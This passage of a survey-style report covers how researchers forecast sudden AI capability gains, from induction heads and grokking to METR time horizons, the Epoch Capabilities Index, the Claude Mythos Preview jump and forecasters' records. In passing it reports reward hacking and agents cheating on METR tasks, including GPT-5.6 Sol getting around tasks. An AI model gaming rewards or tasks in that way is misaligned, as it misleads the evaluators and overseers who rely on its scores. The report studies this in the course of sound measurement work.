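Language models train on most of their text only once, which makes a long gap between memorising and generalising less likely, but sudden learning can still occur. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on an endless supply of new five-digit addition problems, its errors on training and test examples fell together, in separate steps as it learned each digit of the answer.

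The best-studied jump in language models is the arrival of induction, which Howe later forecast. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked it through the training of 34 transformers at Anthropic. Induction is produced by two attention heads, which move information between tokens. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, uses these records to find the token that followed the current one when it last appeared, and raises the probability that the same token comes next.

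To see how much this helped, the researchers compared a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. A model that uses earlier text well should have a lower loss on the later token. Early in training, the gap was below 0.15 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. Between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 and then stayed there for the rest of training. In probability terms, the model's typical advantage on the later token rose from at most 1.16 times to about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed in the same window. In one passage from *Harry Potter*, the model got much better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before. It got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

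The timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement. Transformers with a single layer normally can't form induction heads, and they never show the jump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer could form them, the improvement appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones. Removing induction heads from small models also took away much of their ability to use earlier text. For large models, the researchers had only correlations, based in some cases on 15 snapshots of training.

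This transition was large enough to leave a small bump in the overall loss curve, but most would not be. Olsson and colleagues note that an ability such as arithmetic would be microscopic on that curve, so a developer who watched only total loss would miss it. A sudden change may also be made up of smoother ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads moved gradually towards induction and together produced the sharp change.

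### Timing a transition that researchers already know

Because induction heads form in so many models, researchers can look for a rule that gives the date. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this one:

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens at which the heads form, B is the number of texts in each training update, C is the length of each text in tokens, and T is a constant of about 574,000. For updates of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed results in models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. A developer knows B and C before training starts, so the formula can forecast when the heads will form, but it covers only this one transition, which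 researchers had already seen many times.

The formula gives the same date for every run with the same settings. Howe's method can give different dates for such runs because its prediction is based on when the simpler component that induction needs has formed in each one. Howe fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. The predicted interval contained the true date in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule used a fixed number of steps between component and ability. This was clearly wrong, because the delay more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. A ratio worked better, with the ability arriving at about 1.19 times the step at which the component had formed. In a further blind test, that version was right in all five runs.

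Howe also examined public models. In OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute AI2, the component was present after 1 billion tokens, but the ability was not. The ability had appeared by the 21-billion-token checkpoint. The order matches the small experiments, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how much warning a developer would have had.

Other skills may appear in a predictable order, although *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* showed that their timing varies between training runs. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerged in much the same order across model families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. By comparing the internal signals associated with different tasks, its method could also predict the learning curve of a task made up of simpler ones without testing the model on it. A developer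 could use this order to notice that a model is ahead of schedule, but it would help less with an ability that has no known place in the order.

### Looking for transitions without a test

Researchers can't write tests in advance for abilities they don't know to look for. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding skills that no one has named in advance. Many sudden improvements at different times can add up to a smooth overall loss curve. To separate them, POLCA splits the change in loss by training example and by the direction in which the parameters moved, then groups examples whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed the positions of the digits, and POLCA also identified the skill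 of carrying a digit. In English text, it found interpretable groups.

POLCA makes progress on the naming problem, but it works only after training has finished. It builds its set of directions from checkpoints saved throughout training and discards any direction that didn't reduce loss by the end. A person then has to look at each group and work out what the model learned.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that is closer to practical size. Each of its layers contains many subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. After the model had fitted a group of training texts, the routes those texts took through the experts kept growing more similar, and scores on related benchmark questions rose later. Measures of these routes correlated strongly with the scores and required almost no computation.

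The researchers call this local grokking, because different groups of data went through it at different times. It is doubtful that this is the same effect as in modular arithmetic. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that, outside algorithmic puzzles, experimenters have had to induce grokking by starting networks with parameter values far larger than usual. Li and colleagues also had only ten checkpoints, and they decided which texts the model had memorised partly by comparing each loss with its value at the end of training, which a developer doesn't have in the middle of a run.

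A more general signal might come from the geometry of training. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that, in modular arithmetic experiments, curvature away from the main path of training rose tenfold to a thousandfold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Howe's results give reason for caution about such signals. One general-purpose probe, which needed no labelled answers, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning of grokking. But in a follow-up test with criteria set in advance, it raised false alarms on networks that never generalised, and turned out to respond largely to the experimenter's changes to training.

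Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence that a model's internals can provide early warning is retrospective. Forecasting is further along for some specific behaviours. They cite a 2026 study of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its users would not want. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, the study's predictor would rate the first as more likely to do so about 82% of the time.

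They also describe how a developer could act on a warning. The developer would track a chosen quantity during training, set its acceptable range beforehand, intervene if it leaves that range, and test the model again. Researchers have demonstrated separate steps of this procedure, but no published system carries out all of them at scale. The largest models in the studies described here had 13 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020. The procedure also still requires someone to choose the right quantity before the ability appears.

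## Capability trend lines and the jump to Claude Mythos Preview

A developer who doesn't know which ability to watch can track overall capability instead and look for a bend in the trend. The two main measures are the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. Both faced a hard test in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored well above the company's earlier trend.

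### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that works through a task in many steps, a large set of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates. The agent attempts each task six times, and staff check the results for cheating. METR then fits an S-shaped curve, which can be written like this:

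P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. If β were 0.8, the curve would give it a 77% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes. Actual results vary more among tasks of similar length than the curve suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

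The horizon describes how hard a task is. When an agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people whom METR times are also new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would often be quicker than they are.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial because a computer has to be able to score them, none involves working with other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes. Witkin also considers the human sample small and biased, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That may be right about the level of the curve, but a change in how fast it rises could still be informative, provided the tasks stay comparable as models improve.

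### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before models solve nearly everything in them. Epoch AI explains that the ECI avoids this problem by linking 41 benchmarks through the models that have been tested on more than one. Suppose an old model was tested on benchmarks A and B, and a new one on B and C. Their scores on B show how far apart the models are, which helps show how much harder C is than A. With enough overlaps, a single calculation can place every model and every benchmark on one scale.

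Each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the small model GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of AIME, a school mathematics competition, but 19% on FrontierMath, so its capability is above the difficulty of the mock AIME and below that of FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

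Epoch AI's scale has no natural unit, so it was fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a 15-point gap between two models represents about 12 months of progress. This conversion assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale, which depends on the shape of the fitted curves.

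### From seven months to three

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, the best models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR suspected that the doubling had sped up in 2024, but it had data on few recent models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated faster doubling in recent years.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
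|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row of the new estimates reuses old results for models before 2023. Doubling every 196 days means growing about 3.6 times a year, while doubling every 89 days means growing about 17 times a year.

Part of the difference between the columns comes from the change in tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to 214 minutes, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the doubling time also fell from 196 days to 109 on the original tasks alone, so the new tasks didn't create the acceleration.

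The method of calculation can also change the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions a more basic assumption, that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. Fithian reanalysed the 228 tasks with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

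On METR's new tasks, GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of 60 minutes. Models crossed the flat stretch between those releases, so some of the rapid doubling in that period may have happened because that stretch was easy to cross. The flat stretch can't explain the fast growth from one hour to several.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

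A curve that bends upwards will nearly always fit noisy past data at least as well as a straight line, because it is more flexible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them.

The researchers used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index they built from mathematics benchmarks and another they built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. To each they fitted eight curves. The slowest was a straight line. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date:

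y = a + b / (t₀ − t)

Here t is time and t₀ is the date at which the curve goes vertical. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of the record and measured its error on later models. They then added one more observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this until they reached the end of the record. They had decided in advance that their main measure would be errors over the following six months. They also reran the comparison with observations left out to check whether the result depended on a single release.

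Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the ECI grew 90% faster after April 2024 and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024.

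WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change. The other three measures are weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Because they share this bias, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measures would be.

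A more serious limit for spotting runaway progress is that the test's data could not reliably show whether progress had moved to a faster steady pace or kept speeding up. Two straight lines describe the first case and a hyperbola describes the second. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not pin down the growth rate. The curve that predicted best also depends on a type of model that appeared in autumn 2024, so nobody could have used it to forecast the change beforehand.

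### The jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. The model drew attention mainly for its skill at hacking, but it also stood out on Anthropic's version of the ECI, usually called the AECI.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic combines these with Epoch's public data, but few results overlap, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, Anthropic picks an earlier model as a breakpoint, fits one line to the results before it and another to those after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

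With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28, but this larger ratio depends almost entirely on one new model.

One analyst read the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the old rate, scores would have risen 2.6 points in the two months between the models, so Mythos Preview was roughly five points above the trend. The eight-point gain would normally have taken about six months. The analyst also multiplied the two months by the slope ratio of 4.28 and got about 8.6 months of progress. Todd also estimated about six months of progress in two, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* By AI Impacts' measure, which subtracts the time that actually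 passed, the discontinuity was between four and seven months, far below the group's ten-year threshold.

### Sixteen hours or eighty-seven

The same analyst tried to convert the jump into a time horizon. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and horizons had recently been doubling about every three months. At that rate, 8.6 months of progress would bring nearly 2.9 doublings and a horizon of 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. Todd used the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's results and expected about 40 hours.

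On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) gave a lower forecast of about 16 hours by comparing capability scores with METR horizons for 19 models.

METR had tested an early version of the model in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 87-hour figure is well above that interval. Donahue's forecast matches METR's 16-hour figure, but that figure was a minimum, so the match doesn't show that the forecast was correct.

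METR's results alone would not have shown a jump. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, which contains the whole interval for Mythos Preview. David Rein of METR had warned about such results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### Why METR ran out of hard tasks

To find a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. If the model solves nearly all of them, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the hardest tasks, and the estimate depends on how steeply the analyst assumes the curve falls. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A different result on one of those five changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. When METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May, it also added a warning that measurements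 above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR had already written in January that the new suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, because someone has to design each one, make sure that a computer can score it and pay skilled people to attempt it. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

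*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off that more careful statistics can't remove for a test with a fixed number of questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test can detect small differences, but only among models near that level. If they range from easy to very hard, the test covers more models but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisy. A sudden gain moves a model towards the top of the test's range, where tasks are scarce because earlier models gave people little reason to build them.

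Combining benchmarks helps only if some of them are still hard. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were easier than the level at which the index placed Mythos Preview, which made the model's score more uncertain. The 80% horizon is much shorter, so it can rise further before METR's tasks become too short to measure it. Todd expected it to be about 6 hours for Mythos Preview, well within the range of those tasks, and suggested watching it instead.

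METR ran into a different problem in June 2026, when it could not produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert lists the case under cheating. When an agent succeeds by getting around a task, METR learns little about its ability, and if staff remove too many such results, they have less data for estimating the horizon.

### Who predicted it, and what caused it

There is little sign that anyone outside Anthropic forecast that a jump this large would come when it did. The analyst who calculated the 87-hour figure had recently written about the likely pace of progress and admitted to having completely failed to anticipate the jump. Donahue predicted how Mythos Preview would do on one test after seeing its results on others, which is useful but different from forecasting the jump itself.

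Soon after the model came out, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the result should not have been surprising for a model larger than Anthropic's Opus series, because it gained from size as well as from the passage of time. Todd noted that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Outsiders could have expected a result above the trend if they had known that Anthropic was about to train such a model successfully, but that would have required information from inside the company, which a trend line through earlier releases doesn't contain.

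In its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The company had interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that these accounts were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were research-sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail.

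The statement is evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview resulted from AI improving AI, but it can't rule out a feedback loop that began afterwards. A model can speed up research only once researchers have it, so any effect of Mythos Preview on its successors would have appeared months later.

Some critics doubted that progress had accelerated across the industry. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public index and found that Claude models had moved from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, with no break in the trend for the best models overall. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion meant much, and Todd noted that an error in how Anthropic had set its scale probably made even the converted score slightly too high.

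Mowshowitz accepted the comparison but thought that Claude models should be judged against earlier Claude models. Claude models had consistently scored lower on the public index than their abilities suggested, so an end to that pattern would itself be a change. Both comparisons can be right, since a company can make a sudden gain by catching up with its rivals. Comparing Claude models with each other is more useful for detecting a feedback loop at Anthropic.

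### One step or a steeper slope

A single high score can't show whether progress jumped once or moved to a faster rate. Suppose an index usually rises by 1.25 points a month, and a new model released after two months raises it by 7.5 points instead of 2.5. The total gain after four months will be 10 points if this was a one-off jump of five points, or 15 if the faster rate continues.

That five-point difference is smaller than the usual uncertainty about a single model. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, ran from about 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI later adopted a method that compares models directly and gives better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Even so, an analyst would probably want several more releases before deciding whether the change was a one-time jump or a steeper trend.

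Todd considered four explanations for the jump in the spring. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. Models might be learning general planning and error-correction skills that would keep helping on longer tasks, or AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the fluke and the compute increase most plausible and thought the productivity gains were too small to explain the jump.

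The next releases seemed consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend. That is weak evidence, because nine days left almost no time for Mythos Preview to contribute to Opus 4.7's development.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an internal system called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company judged Model 2 somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 but said the gain was not as large as the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress at the old rate.

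The index may have understated Model 2's gains in AI research. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work rather than giving it the broad skills that raise a general index. A feedback loop in AI research could therefore strengthen while the company's main capability score barely moved.

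By November, the case for a steeper slope was stronger. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos Preview could still explain the results from public models alone, but that unreleased models make this explanation untenable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that, with unreleased models included, Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

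By a rough calculation, adding a single five-point step to the old rate of 15.7 points a year would make that year's total gain about 1.3 times the usual one. If the step came halfway through the year, a straight line fitted to that year's results could show growth at about 1.5 times the old rate. One step could therefore explain the bottom of METR's interval but not its central estimate.

The later evidence thus suggests that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and that Mythos Preview was an early and unusually large part of the speed-up. A faster rate alone does not show runaway progress, because steady progress at twice the old speed would still follow a straight line on the index.

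### The yardsticks at the end of 2026

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research. These capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", according to the rest of its title. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

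The update also includes tasks that a computer can't easily grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the caution in Epoch's April study, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply where nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good. A self-improving AI would have to choose research directions well, and those choices are also hard to check quickly.

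Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5, which came out a little over a year earlier. At the rate of progress since 2024, a gain of that size would take roughly 13 months, so the best public score had stayed close to its trend, even while Anthropic's internal index was rising faster.

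Separate scores for mathematics and software show differences between models that a single score can leave out. Astra led in mathematics with 170, but its software score of 164 was below Fable 5.1's 167. A company that wants to know whether AI could speed up its own research would learn more from the software score.

Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, then took the top two places on the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

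Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters who convert ECI scores into time horizons greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks an AI can finish. The evidence is data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This gap is a good reason not to treat an 87-hour horizon as two weeks of an employee's work. It doesn't show that progress has stopped accelerating, because the tasks people give an AI also change as they learn what it can do.

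## The record of people who forecast AI progress

Forecasters have extended AI trend lines to future dates and committed to numbers in contests, surveys and one very detailed scenario, and enough of those dates have passed to score them. A forecaster can misjudge the level AI will reach by a given date or the date on which it will reach a given level, which are often two ways of describing the same mistake. A forecaster can also get the shape of the curve wrong, for example by expecting steady growth just as progress starts to speed up.

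### Two contests that underestimated AI

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest with prizes for predicting AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' combined prediction was 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress the forecasters had expected to take nearly four years took less than one.

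Models also beat the prediction on MMLU, scoring 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%. Steinhardt wrote in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the true results fell at the far upper end of the predicted distributions, and that he and other experts had underestimated progress too. But the forecasters were slightly too optimistic about a test of whether image classifiers can cope with deliberately altered pictures, where models scored 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%.

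The average payout was about $20 per question, which may have discouraged effort, and the contest's website limited how wide a range people could give. But Steinhardt also paid a specialist forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. The group put the chance of a score above 50% by 2026 at only about one in four.

The MATH result was a sudden gain, published on the forecasts' target date. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecasters' error would have been much smaller. To predict a yearly score, forecasters had to anticipate both the trend and the release dates of individual models.

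The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which covered far more than AI, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks and competitions.

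| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. General caution about new technology can't explain why they underestimated AI.

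Experts did better on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute thinks this is because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such a rule does well until the trend changes, so its success gives little reassurance that progress won't accelerate. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on existential risk, so we can't use the scores to decide whose long-term warnings to believe.

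### A threefold acceleration, defined in advance

Test scores are only indirectly related to whether AI will speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot study in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about that directly. All the experts had some experience of forecasting AI trends. One had a doctorate in computer science, another a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done machine-learning research.

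The participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The study measured progress by growth in effective compute, which is how much more compute a team would have needed to match a later, stronger model using an earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice as much compute as the earlier one, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute had grown fourfold.

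A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a demanding standard because it requires the yearly growth factor to be cubed. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, or a millionfold in six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year.

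Judging whether two very different models perform equally well is hard, because no single benchmark suits both and text-prediction error doesn't reflect improvements from later training. The study therefore based the comparison on how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' economic value. Economic value is closer to what people care about but harder to measure, and METR saw signs that some participants had understood the terms differently.

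The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to start growing much faster, and that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up.

They then made the same estimate assuming that AI had reached various milestones. When they assumed that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. Such evidence would remove most of the disagreement, mainly because the superforecasters would change their estimates. Scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would make little difference, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

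The groups still disagreed widely about what an acceleration would do to the world. They considered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI and expected AGI to transform energy use, whereas superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such a transformation.

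The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The definition also compares totals over two years, so one enormous jump would satisfy it as well as a sustained acceleration would.

### Scoring *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. It contains enough numbers and dates for readers to check it against events.

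*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the project's own assessment of its forecasts. It scores each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means that reality was on schedule and 0.5 means that it was moving half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65, so a year of progress in the scenario took about a year and a half in reality.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
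| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The software score had started at 72%, so models made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Other forecasters made a similar pair of errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey run by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, but the result was 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

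The overall pace depends on how the graders combine the predictions. A plain average over individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned compute, so the graders preferred to average over categories. The original forecast was also sometimes unclear. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error.

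*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that when the project graded the scenario again in August 2026, it put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of this improvement may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor one for SWE-bench. The project also recorded some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and leading US companies had not reached the level of security that the scenario gave OpenBrain. The largest error was in the prediction of public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey the project had chosen.

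In a September 2026 essay on Noah Smith's blog, Ramez Naam found a much larger gap by comparing *AI 2027* with work inside AI companies. The scenario predicted that by July 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 11 hours. On OpenAI's own research tasks that month, AI reached that success rate only for tasks that take people about 15 minutes, or one forty-fourth as long.

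Naam acknowledged that this was not a like-for-like comparison. The scenario did much better on benchmarks. METR estimated about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam's own conversion from ECI scores gave about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The scenario therefore seems to have been roughly right about benchmarks, perhaps a few months early, but far too optimistic if readers took its figures to describe everyday research. Naam, who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely, also conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

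### What AI researchers expected

People who build AI systems might foresee AI progress better than outsiders do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other businesses and non-profits.

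Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps people program, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole research cycles.

The participants disagreed about how difficult the path would be. Those at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen of them distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what research to do, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews.

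Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail and had seen internal progress. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI, and some pointed out that companies have to impress investors. One doctoral student said that raising such scenarios in academia could make a person look like a crackpot.

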